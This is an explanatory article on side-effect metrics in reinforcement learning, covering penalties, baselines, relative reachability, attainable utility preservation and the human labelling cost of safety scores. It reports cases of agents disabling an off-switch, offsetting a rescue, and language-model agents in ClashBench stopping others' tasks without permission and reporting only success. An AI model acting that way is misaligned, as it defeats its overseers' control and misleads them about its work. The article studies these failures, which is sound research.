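# The cost of human judgement in side-effect safety metrics, and how reusable safety policies reduce it

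## What side effects are and how training uses a safety score

In artificial intelligence research, a side effect is a change an agent causes in its environment that its task did not require and that people would not want. A side-effect metric is a rule or procedure for scoring how much of this harm the agent has done. A program can compute some of these metrics, while others need a person to judge whether what the agent did was bad. People can make a handful of these judgements, but an agent in training acts thousands or millions of times, and the usual training methods need a score for every action. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train with fewer human judgements and to reuse judgements from one task on another.

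### A robot, a box and a vase

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave an example that later authors have kept using. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. They argue that a robot rewarded only for moving the box will probably knock the vase over.

The robot here is the agent and the room is its environment. The state describes where the robot, the box and the vase are at one moment, and whether the vase is whole. An action is one move by the robot. Each action leads to a new state and brings a reward, which is a number. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, often by giving each possible action a probability. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the box arrives or time runs out. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy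 with the largest expected sum of rewards, where "expected" means averaged over the possible random outcomes.

The mathematical model behind this vocabulary is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the probabilities of the starting states. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything about the past that bears on what comes next. The quantity to maximise, for a policy π, is

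J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over episodes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The state includes whether the vase is whole, but the reward doesn't depend on it. Two episodes that deliver the box in the same number of steps therefore earn the same total reward, even if the agent breaks the vase in one of them. If going through the vase saves even one step, that route earns more. A better learning algorithm would only find that shortcut more reliably.

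A designer can give the robot a negative reward for knocking over the vase. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works for a vase the designer has thought of, but they worry that the robot could cause many other disruptions, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and that listing them all in advance may not be feasible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, lists its own examples, including scratched furniture and collisions with people.

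In the talk slides *Measuring side effects*, Krakovna defines side effects as disruptions that the agent's objective does not require. A robot can deliver the box without breaking the vase, but a cook can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so only the broken vase would be a side effect. This definition leaves out whether anyone minds the disruption. Amodei and colleagues add that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. A program can sometimes work out whether a change was necessary, but deciding whether people would object to it takes human judgement.

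*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) classifies side effects by whether the agent can avoid them and by severity, from mild ones that people can largely ignore to safety-critical failures. For example, a robot that pushes a box over a rug may dirty the rug, and in some rooms it may have no other route. The designer then has to weigh completing the task against the harm, which requires a numerical measure of the harm.

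### How a policy improves by trial and error

Reinforcement learning methods find a good policy by repeated trials. The robot's first policy is close to random, so it wanders about the room, and only occasionally does an episode end with a delivery. For each action the robot took, the algorithm estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better or worse things went afterwards than they usually do from that state. The algorithm then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, and the robot tries again.

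Several of the experiments on side effects use one algorithm of this kind, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO alternates between two phases. It runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps and records what happened, and then it makes several passes over that record to improve the policy. Repeated passes over the same record are economical but risky, since they can push the policy much further than the evidence warrants. PPO limits the push. For each recorded action with advantage A it takes the ratio ρ of the action's new probability to its old one, and it maximises the average of

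min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the ends of the band. With ε = 0.2, an action that turned out well brings no further gain once its probability has risen by a fifth, so the optimisation has no reason to go on raising it in that round.

The limit makes a large difference in practice. Schulman and colleagues trained on seven simulated robotics tasks and scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without the limit, it averaged −0.39, largely because it ended far worse than random on one task. Each training run lasted one million steps, and the simulator supplied a reward at every step at almost no cost. A safety score would also have to be available at every step to shape the policy in the same way.

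### Subtracting a penalty

Let c stand for the cost of an action in a state: a number that says how unsafe the action was, and that designers keep apart from the reward r. The simplest way to use it is to train on

r − λc

in place of r, where λ (lambda) is a fixed number that sets how much reward a unit of harm is worth. The learning algorithm itself needs no change. Krakovna writes the same trade-off with a β for the λ.

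An example shows what λ does. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and each step loses 1. The direct route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase. A detour takes 7 steps and drags the box over a rug, which leaves a faint mark. A person has scored the harm of a broken vase at 1 and the harm of the mark at 0.1. The robot can also stand still, which earns nothing and harms nothing. We set γ to 1 to keep the sums short.

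| Option | Reward | Cost | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 10 | Total at λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 6 | 1 | **6** | −4 | −44 |
| Detour | 3 | 0.1 | 3 | **2** | −2 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Without a penalty, the direct route is best. The detour becomes better when 3 − 0.1λ exceeds 6 − λ, which happens when λ is above about 3.3. When λ is above 30, the penalty for even the mark on the rug outweighs the reward for the delivery, so the best policy is to do nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* contains a playable version of the same choice. The agent earns reward for reaching a goal, but a box stands in the way. The designers want the agent to take the longer path, which leaves the box where the agent can still move it back.

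The table in this example shows the right range for λ, but a designer with a real task has no such table, and the usable range may be narrow. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost, computed by the simulator, for leaving a smaller safe zone. The robot ran the circle and incurred enormous costs when the penalty coefficient was 1, but at 5 it kept the cost down and never learned to earn any reward.

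The change is more gradual in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), a grid game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple cells live, die and form patterns according to their neighbours. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red ones. The reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns that lie in between, so these correspond to the vase. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO and subtracted λ from the reward for every cell that differed from its state at the start. A program did all the scoring. On the building task in a static world, larger penalties reduced both damage and performance. Agents without a penalty achieved 48% of the possible performance and scored 0.35 for damage to the green patterns, where 1 is the most damage possible. The figures were 42% and 0.21 at λ = 1, and 27% and 0.13 at λ = 2.

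The penalty is useful only if c measures harm the agent causes. Wainwright and Eckersley also tested a task in which the agent only had to find the exit, among patterns that change by themselves. A penalty of 0.1 cut the share of completed levels from 64% to under 7% and did not reduce damage to the green patterns. Tuning λ cannot fix this problem, because a comparison with the starting state counts every natural change as harm and so penalizes the agent for events it did not cause.

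### Setting a limit

The other way to use a safety score leaves the reward alone and sets a ceiling on harm. A constrained Markov decision process is an MDP with one or more cost functions added, each with a limit d. The task becomes: maximise J(π) over all policies for which

J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_C(π) adds up the costs of an episode and averages over episodes, exactly as J(π) does with rewards. The designer no longer has to guess an exchange rate between deliveries and vases. A limit such as "one broken vase in a hundred deliveries" is also something that people outside the laboratory can discuss, which is hard to say of a λ.

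The limit applies to the average cost, though, so the robot can stay within it and still break vases. With d = 0.1, the best permitted policy is always to take the detour. With d = 0.2, the best policy is to take the direct route, and break a vase, in one episode out of nine on average. This brings the average cost to exactly 0.2 and earns slightly more reward than always taking the detour. With d = 0, the robot is not allowed even to mark the rug, so it stands still.

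In practice the two formulations run on much the same machinery. The common method, Lagrangian relaxation, turns the constrained problem into

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d )

and alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, λ tends to rise while the policy violates the constraint and to fall otherwise. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) makes the link explicit: the method amounts to ordinary training on r − λc, with λ updated alongside. The penalty has become a thermostat.

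*CSPO* (2026) notes that standard Lagrangian updates can oscillate when the cost reacts strongly to small changes in the policy, and proposes a correction. Achiam and colleagues saw a similar problem with their four-legged robot. It stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, about 350 rounds into training, and the cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Their own algorithm recalculates the multiplier at every update, and in simulation it held the cost close to the limit throughout training. It estimates the cost from newly recorded episodes each time, so it needs as steady a supply of cost values as the fixed penalty does.

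### Scores for training and scores for testing

A designer may also want a safety score to find out how safe a finished agent is, which is much less demanding. Wainwright and Eckersley used separate measures for training and testing in SafeLife. The penalty during training was the crude count of changed cells, which a program can update at every step without simulating anything. For testing, they wanted a fairer comparison, between the world the agent left behind and the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Choosing this comparison state, called the baseline, and a way to measure the distance from it is a research problem of its own. Their program sampled 1,000 states after the end of each episode and another 1,000 from a run without the agent, then measured how far the patterns had shifted. They kept this measure out of training because it takes a lot of computation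 and because an agent that trains on the test measure may learn to satisfy it without learning anything more general.

Training can require far more safety scores than testing. The SafeLife agents became competent within about two million training steps, each of which could require a penalty. Testing a finished agent on one type of task took 1,000 scores, because the agent played each of 100 fixed levels ten times. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright, 2020) also used a score for every step in training and for every episode in testing. It repeated the test on 100 levels after every 100,000 training steps, which is one test episode for every 1,000 steps.

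In all of these experiments a program produced both kinds of score, so the difference was a matter of computing time. If a person did the scoring instead, judging a thousand finished episodes would be tedious but possible, while judging two million single steps would be impossible for almost any project. Amodei and colleagues described this difficulty in 2016 and called it scalable oversight. They suggest that the ideal training objective might be how happy a user would be with the agent's work after spending a few hours examining it in detail, but nobody has time to do that for every training example. Training then relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and these may well leave out side effects that a careful look would have caught.

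A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over the furniture, so what counts as harm may vary less between agents than their jobs do. If so, people might not have to judge everything again for each new agent. How much of what counts as harm is shared between tasks, and what happens to training when only a person can provide the safety score?

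## Which side-effect measures need a human judge

A program can score side effects without a person's help if its designer supplies a baseline state for comparison and a deviation measure, which turns the gap between the baseline and the actual state into a number. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treated these as separate choices and showed that each can cause its own kind of bad behaviour. If s is the actual state, s′ the baseline and d the deviation measure, the agent trains on

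r − λ · d(s; s′)

This is the penalised reward r − λc again, with a computed number in place of a person's judgement of the harm.

### What would have happened otherwise

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which SafeLife's training penalty used. It goes wrong in any world that changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as fast without touching the dish. But once the customer eats the sushi, that can't be undone, so a penalty relative to the starting state gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. Agents did this under two of the three deviation measures the team tried.

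The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline creates a different problem when the task is to rescue something. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the inaction world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

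*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop an agent from rescuing a vase and then breaking it to cancel the penalty for the rescue. The program compares each action with doing nothing at that step, starting from the agent's current state. The agent is then penalised once for the rescue, and breaking the vase afterwards doesn't remove that penalty. However, this comparison can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the baseline already includes the broken vase by the time it falls. The usual remedy is to simulate what happens after the action and after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on, and compare the results. This requires a model of the environment.

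Even this remedy has a gap. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalised as soon as it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of the default outcome, and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper recommends returning to a baseline that runs from the start of the episode, which brings back the incentive to offset.

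Whether offsetting is bad depends on what the agent undoes. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that rescuing the vase is the purpose of the task, while opening the door is only a means to go shopping. People want the agent to close the door afterwards but not to undo the rescue. None of the baselines they review distinguishes the two cases, and they regard the problem as unsolved.

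### How SafeLife scores a finished episode

Wainwright and Eckersley chose the inaction baseline for SafeLife's test metric, which compares averages over two samples of 1,000 states rather than two single states. Some levels contain spawners, which create new living cells at random, and the patterns around them never settle. Two runs of such a level without an agent would end differently, so comparing their final boards would show damage that no agent had caused.

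Both samples cover the same stretch of time. The first starts from the board the agent left, and the second starts from a board that has run without an agent for as long as the episode lasted. For each square x and each type of cell, the metric computes a density ρ(x), the share of the 1,000 states in which that square holds that type. A pattern that never changes has density 1 on its own squares and 0 elsewhere. A region that keeps changing has fractional densities, which are similar in both samples if the agent left the region alone.

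The program compares the two sets of densities using the earth-mover distance. It treats each density as a pile of earth and finds the way to reshape one set of piles into the other with the smallest total penalty. Moving one unit by k squares, counted along rows and columns, has a penalty of tanh(k/5). This is about 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five and 0.96 for ten, and it never exceeds 1. Adding or removing a unit has a penalty of 1. Shifting a pattern slightly therefore has a small penalty, while destroying it has about the same penalty as moving it to the far side of the board.

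*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) gives an example with seven green cells on a board. The agent places a grey cell next to one green structure, which becomes unstable and dies out a few steps later. The earth-mover distance is 4, and dividing it by the number of green cells on the undisturbed board gives a score of 4/7, or about 0.57. An agent that disturbs nothing scores 0, and one that destroys every green cell scores 1.

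Random patterns add some noise. With 1,000 sampled states, a board full of spawned cells shows a deviation of about 10% of those cells even when the agent never touched them. This error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

The score can also rise above 1 if the agent's cells cause the green patterns to spread. Burden and colleagues say that whether this overgrowth is worse than wiping out every green cell depends on what the cells represent and on one's moral philosophy. The program can score both outcomes, but a person has to decide whether the higher score is worse.

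Wainwright and Eckersley wanted a modest heuristic that makes sense in this game and agrees with human intuition. They don't claim to have defined harm, and they write that a full account of an agent's effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility. Their heuristic therefore penalizes small movements only lightly and treats two random regions of similar density as nearly the same. They also decided that the safety score should cover only green cells, because the yellow patterns around a spawner grow back after a disturbance and the green ones don't. People made all of these judgements once, before training began.

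The score covers only green cells, so it would make a poor penalty for training. It would teach the agent to avoid green cells specifically, which Wainwright and Eckersley call cheating. They want an agent trained with a colour-independent penalty to learn that some patterns are harder to restore than others.

### Measuring lost options

Counting changed cells is a flawed training penalty because it penalizes sliding a box aside as much as wedging it into a corner. Several researchers therefore measure what the agent has made impossible instead.

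Relative reachability, the measure in the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, starts from how easily the agent can get from one state to another:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[ γᴺ ]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes from state x to state y, and γ is again a discount between 0 and 1. If y is out of reach, R is 0. The deviation measure is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

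d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

where |S| is the number of states. As an illustration, take a world of 20 states, all reachable from the baseline, and set γ to 1 so that R is simply 1 or 0. If pushing a box to the right puts 2 states out of reach, the penalty is 0.1. If pushing it into a corner puts 12 out of reach, the penalty is 0.6. An older measure considers only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. When both pushes make that impossible, it gives the maximum penalty of 1 to each, and the agent may as well take the shorter route through the corner.

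In the box world, simulated agents using the older measure pushed the box into the corner under every baseline, while those using relative reachability took the longer, safer path. With the stepwise baseline, agents using relative reachability also avoided taking the sushi and putting the vase back. A program did all the scoring, but it needed a perfect simulator to work out the baseline. It also tracked reachability between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not feasible beyond grid worlds.

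Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces the states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions that have nothing to do with the task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could still collect under auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then did its best. With ∅ for doing nothing, Turner and colleagues define

Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

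and train the agent on

r − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the size of the auxiliary rewards does not matter. A broken vase reduces the agent's ability to achieve any goal that involves the vase. The absolute value means that gains in ability also cost something. This is deliberate: an agent that escapes being switched off can achieve more of almost every goal, and Turner and colleagues wanted a penalty for that too.

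Surprisingly, randomly drawn auxiliary rewards are good enough. Turner and colleagues used 30 by default, but as few as five sufficed. They tested agents in five grid worlds, with a box in a corner, a person in the way, an off-switch, the vase on the belt and a moving pallet that the agent should leave alone. The full version avoided the side effect in all five, while versions with a different baseline or a penalty on losses only each failed at least one. Relative reachability failed two, but Turner and colleagues attribute this to its baseline and losses-only penalty and expect it to pass with theirs. The version that passed all five planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, but the one that learned without a model disabled its off-switch.

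Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied AUP to SafeLife, which has billions of states, compared with dozens in the grid worlds. They used a single auxiliary reward and did not choose it by hand. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent another million steps learning the Q-function for that reward before it began training on the penalised task reward.

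They compared AUP agents with PPO agents that had no penalty, and measured side effects with the SafeLife metric for green cells. On the easier building task, AUP agents caused 28% of the side effects of the unpenalised agents. With random spawners on the board, they caused 39% and earned 11% more reward. They did less well on the other two tasks, causing 63% as much damage and earning less reward on a building task with more green cells, and avoiding only a quarter of the damage on a removal task. Penalising the crude count of changed cells reduced side effects more in both of those static tasks, but with spawners present the agent usually wandered about without earning any reward. The tests also used the same levels as the training, so they give no evidence about unfamiliar levels.

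The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues arrives at a similar penalty by asking why side effects matter at all. Their answer is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. The agent therefore receives an additional reward for leaving the world in a state from which it could carry out other tasks:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

Here F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps it takes to complete task i from state s, and β sets the importance of future tasks. D(s) is 1 at the end of an episode and 1 − γ before that. In the experiments, every state was an equally likely goal.

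On its own, this reward makes the agent take the sushi, since a future task might involve sushi. The designer therefore adds a baseline policy. The agent then gets credit for a future task only as far as the task would also have been possible under that policy. In a world without randomness, Vᵢ(s) is replaced by the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′), and the incentives are the same as under relative reachability.

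An agent that learned the exact version caused no side effects in three test worlds and did not interfere with the sushi. The exact version ran out of memory on a fourth world, a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural network approximation could handle that puzzle and averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three without the additional reward. Krakovna and colleagues assume that the designer already has a suitable baseline policy and leave choosing one to others.

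### Harm as a value judgement

All of these measures quantify change, but they do little to determine whether a change is harmful. In the kitchen example, relative reachability penalises the broken eggs and the broken vase alike. The agent breaks the eggs only because the reward for an omelette outweighs the penalty, and it spares the vase because the reward for saving a few seconds does not. In effect, the person who set those two rewards and λ decided that the omelette was worth the broken eggs.

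Severity is no easier to compute. Breaking a cheap mug may put as many states out of reach as breaking an heirloom. Lindner and colleagues note that any movement by an agent may change the weather slightly, which matters to nobody, but the same chaotic physics could in principle produce a hurricane. They divide the ideal reward into one part for the task and one for how the agent should treat its environment, and regard impact penalties as a rough approximation of the second. The approximation relies on the assumption that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so most changes are for the worse. Where that is false, penalizing all changes discourages an agent from putting out a fire as well as from starting one.

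People also disagree about which side effects are acceptable. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) account for this by defining a penalty that depends on what the agent did, the environment it was in, and a number θ that represents how much a particular user tolerates. One owner wants the box kept off the rug no matter what, while another would accept some dirt if the clean route took ten times as long. A designer can't look up θ in advance. Saisubramanian and colleagues also consider it practically impossible to identify every side effect at design time, partly because agents work in such varied places and partly because developers and users may come from different cultures. Users can often recognise the harm, but only after watching the agent work.

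### Can a general penalty replace human feedback?

Turner and colleagues write that their agents avoid side effects without anyone specifying what counts as one. This is correct as far as labels go, since nobody judged any step or episode in the experiments on lost options. But the designers still had to choose the baseline, the features that the program compares and the weight of the penalty, and each choice can determine which harms the agent avoids.

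Choosing a baseline can take human judgement. Lindner and colleagues note that doing nothing is harmless for a cleaning robot but disastrous for a car on a motorway. Using inaction as the baseline can also hide other harms. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road will crash if the agent stops steering, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have ruined them anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to know that it is the sensible choice for driving, and it is of no use for any other task.

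The choice of features to compare matters because a sufficiently detailed description of the world changes with every action. If the program compares everything, the agent is penalized for every action and learns to stand still, but if it compares only broad features, someone has to choose which details to leave out. Turner and colleagues avoided this choice in SafeLife by letting a neural network learn its own one-number summary of the world. This may partly explain why the benefit varied so much between tasks, although they did not establish the cause.

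Human judgement is easiest to overlook in the choice of penalty weight. In the relative-reachability experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of λ for each penalty in each world and kept the one that scored best on a measure hidden from the agent. That measure reflected the designers' true preferences, including whether the box ended up in the corner, so the tuning relied on human judgement even though the agent received no labels. Their later paper has a cleaner rule, which is to take the largest β that still lets the agent complete its task. This requires no knowledge of the side effects, but it assumes that the task is always worth whatever damage the agent cannot avoid.

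*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post on the two 2018–2019 penalties, offers a reasonable defence of them. It argues that guaranteeing an agent learns the right goal may be hard, but that making sure it remains able to pursue that goal may be more feasible. The result with random auxiliary goals supports this, since nobody had to know the right goal. To set the penalty's weight, λ, Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a value so large that the agent does nothing useful and reducing it until the agent becomes effective. In their grid worlds, the agent did nothing useful at any λ above 1, because ending an episode at the goal makes every auxiliary goal unattainable. Penalty then equals Scale, so a delivery worth 1 point earns 1 − λ. *Penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation* also reports experimental support for setting the level of impact in small steps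 like this. A person has to watch for the first sign of useful work, but that takes much less effort than labelling.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP from Q-values to arbitrary scoring functions and automatically adjusts λ while the agent is running, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The guarantee is only as good as the method used to recognise those outcomes, so the approach still requires a judgement about which outcomes are undesirable, in place of one about λ.

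The defenders still see a role for people. Krakovna and colleagues expect a built-in penalty to be more robust than learning to avoid side effects from human feedback alone, but they suggest combining the two so that people have to give less feedback. People could supply weights for how much different states matter, or the probabilities of future tasks. Both papers leave this to future work, so how many labels it would save is unknown. Miret and colleagues responded differently to the difficulty of defining a general metric, by designing the safety policy they trained in SafeLife to work with any metric.

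Making a few design decisions per environment takes far less human time than judging every step. But a mistaken baseline affects every episode, not just one example as a mistaken label does, and a program that computes the score from that baseline will not reveal the mistake.

### Software agents

Recent tests of software agents divide the work between programs and judges in a similar way. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents that need a resource another task is already using, such as disk space, a graphics processor or a meeting room. The agent can stop the other task, but nobody has given it permission to. In runs covering 17 models and 268 such conflicts, the agent completed its own task and the other task failed 44.5% of the time. In one case, an agent that had to book a room for a client cancelled a team's recurring meeting and reported only that the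 booking had succeeded.

A program computed the 44.5% figure. Each case includes a health check on the threatened task, stored where the agent cannot see or change it. The check works because the designers planted that task and knew in advance what damage to look for, as SafeLife's designers did with the green cells. It would miss the deletion of a file that no test covers.

Whether the agent interfered on purpose is harder to compute. Xie and colleagues had another language model judge this from the full record of each run, and it found deliberate interference in 57.1% of runs. People checked 50 of its verdicts and found 98% of them correct.

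Other harms involve no unusual change. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen on everyday hazards such as allergies, drug interactions and child safety. Recognising each hazard requires combining two harmless facts. Ordering a dish with nuts changes the world no more than ordering one without, so a measure of lost options would treat the two orders much alike unless it took account of the diner's allergy. The benchmark generates its tasks from 150 structured rules. Its designers used their own judgement to select hazards that a careful human assistant would recognise, so it covers only the kinds of harm they thought of.

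The table shows who or what gives the verdict under each measure, when, and what the measure requires. For every measure except the last, people use their judgement before the verdict, when they make the choices listed in the final column, or after it, when they check a sample.

| Measure | Who or what gives the verdict | When | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of changed cells | Program | Every training step | The starting state |
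| SafeLife test metric | Program | After the episode | A simulator and a choice of which cells matter |
| Relative reachability | Program | Every training step | A simulator, a baseline and reachability between all pairs of states |
| AUP in grid worlds | Program | Every training step | A do-nothing action, auxiliary rewards, and a model to catch delayed effects |
| AUP in SafeLife | Program | Every training step | A do-nothing action and 1.1 million steps of preliminary training |
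| Future-task reward | Program | Every training step | A baseline policy and probabilities for future tasks |
| ClashBench, damage to the other task | Program | After the run | A health check written for that task |
| ClashBench, deliberate interference | Model judge | After the run | The full record of the run and a sample checked by people |
| Harm as a particular user sees it | That user | On seeing what the agent did | The user's time and attention |

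## What human judgement costs during training

If only a person can tell whether an agent did harm, every safety score takes some of that person's time. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) worked out how much. In their scheme, a person watches an agent learn an Atari video game and blocks any action that would cause a catastrophe, which they define as something the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. A classifier then learns from the person's decisions and takes over. The scheme requires human time only until there is enough labelled data to train the classifier.

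### A formula for the time

An observation is one state of the game together with the action the agent proposes. If a person needs t_human seconds on average to judge one observation, and the classifier needs N_all of them, the total time is

C = t_human × N_all

Most of these observations are harmless. The classifier only learns to recognise catastrophes if its training data contains enough of them, and N_cat stands for that number. If the agent attempts one catastrophe in every ρ (rho) observations, the person has to label ρ × N_cat observations to collect them all. So

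C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

In the table-tennis game Pong, the team defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen. The person took 0.8 seconds to label each observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and 120 catastrophes were enough. The person therefore spent 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 15,900 seconds (a little over four hours), on roughly 20,000 labels.

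Saunders and colleagues put the minimum for t_human at 0.1 seconds, because people cannot react much faster. N_cat depends on how varied the harm is, and a paddle near the edge of a screen is about the simplest case. The remaining factor, ρ, depends on how the agent behaves and has no upper limit.

### Why a safer agent costs more to label

After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had mostly learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Saunders and colleagues asked how long the person would have needed to see the same 120 catastrophes if the agent had been this careful from the start. The answer is 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days.

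When an agent is careful, almost all the behaviour a person labels is harmless, so finding each example of a failure takes a lot of labelling. The team may still need those examples, because an agent that learned caution in one environment may not stay cautious in a slightly different one.

Faster learning algorithms don't reliably reduce the overseer's time either. An agent that learns from fewer observations explores its environment sooner, which saves the overseer time. But it also learns to avoid catastrophes sooner, so they become rare in the training data.

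Harms that are hard to reach have the same effect on ρ. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a series of rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, watching them would take two and a half years without a break.

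### Making failures more common

Since ρ is the factor that grows, the obvious way to save time is to make the agent fail more often while the person is watching. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Look Before You Leap* for simulated robots that had to avoid obstacles. During labelling, they hid the collision penalty from the agent so that it would not quickly learn to keep its distance, and they started some episodes close to an obstacle. Labelling took about three hours for the simpler robots (a sliding puck and a two-link arm) and about five for a four-legged one.

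The reported labelling time is about 0.1 seconds per label, the minimum in the 2017 estimate. At that rate, three hours gives 108,000 labels and five hours gives 180,000, far more than in Pong. At ten labels a second, the person was probably marking stretches of a recording rather than making ten separate decisions. The judgement was also very easy because only contact with the obstacle counted as unsafe, so nobody had to work out whether a fast-moving robot could still stop in time.

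Provoking failures in a simulator does no physical damage, but each failure on a real robot would damage equipment. Xu and colleagues suggest using existing logs that contain failures. A more important limitation for side effects is that the designer has to know where a danger is to start an agent near it, so the method only saves time on harms that someone has already thought of.

### What multiplies the bill

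The formula gives the cost of one set of labels, but a research project usually needs many. Suppose training lasts 5 million steps, the team tests the agent on 100 episodes after every 100,000 steps, and a person takes 30 seconds to judge each episode. A single run then requires 50 rounds of 100 judgements, or 5,000 in total, which takes about 42 hours. Miret and colleagues used the same testing schedule in SafeLife, with a program as the judge.

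Those 42 hours only pay for testing. Judging all 5 million training steps at the Pong rate would take about 1,100 hours more.

Labels also go out of date as the policy changes. An agent that moves at random might break a vase by bumping into it, while a more skilled agent might break it by taking a shortcut. A classifier trained on the early accidents has no examples of the shortcut. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the person label more data when the agent's behaviour shifts. They also point out that all the catastrophes in their experiments occurred at the start of a game. Watching until the agent reached the second level of Road Runner would have taken the person orders of magnitude more work.

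The outcome of reinforcement learning depends partly on chance, so researchers train the same agent several times with different random seeds, the numbers that start the random number generator. Xu and colleagues used five seeds on each of five tasks. Researchers also have to try different values for hyperparameters, the settings that the algorithm does not learn. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values for one of these, the penalty weight λ. The table applies these numbers to the example, with three tasks.

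| Runs | Judgements | Hours at 30 s each |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 5,000 | 42 |
| Five seeds | 25,000 | 208 |
| Five seeds for each of eight penalty weights | 200,000 | 1,667 |
| The same on three tasks | 600,000 | 5,000 |

The last row is nearly three years of full-time work. A team could reduce this to 1,500 hours by trying the eight weights with one seed and running the other four seeds only for the best weight, which takes 12 runs per task instead of 40. Both totals assume that every run needs its own judgements, which is no longer true if several agents can use the same trained safety component.

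### Why rare harms need so many judgements

People also have to judge many episodes to show that a finished agent is safe. Suppose the agent does harm in a fraction p of its episodes. The probability that n independent episodes all pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

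p ≈ 3/n

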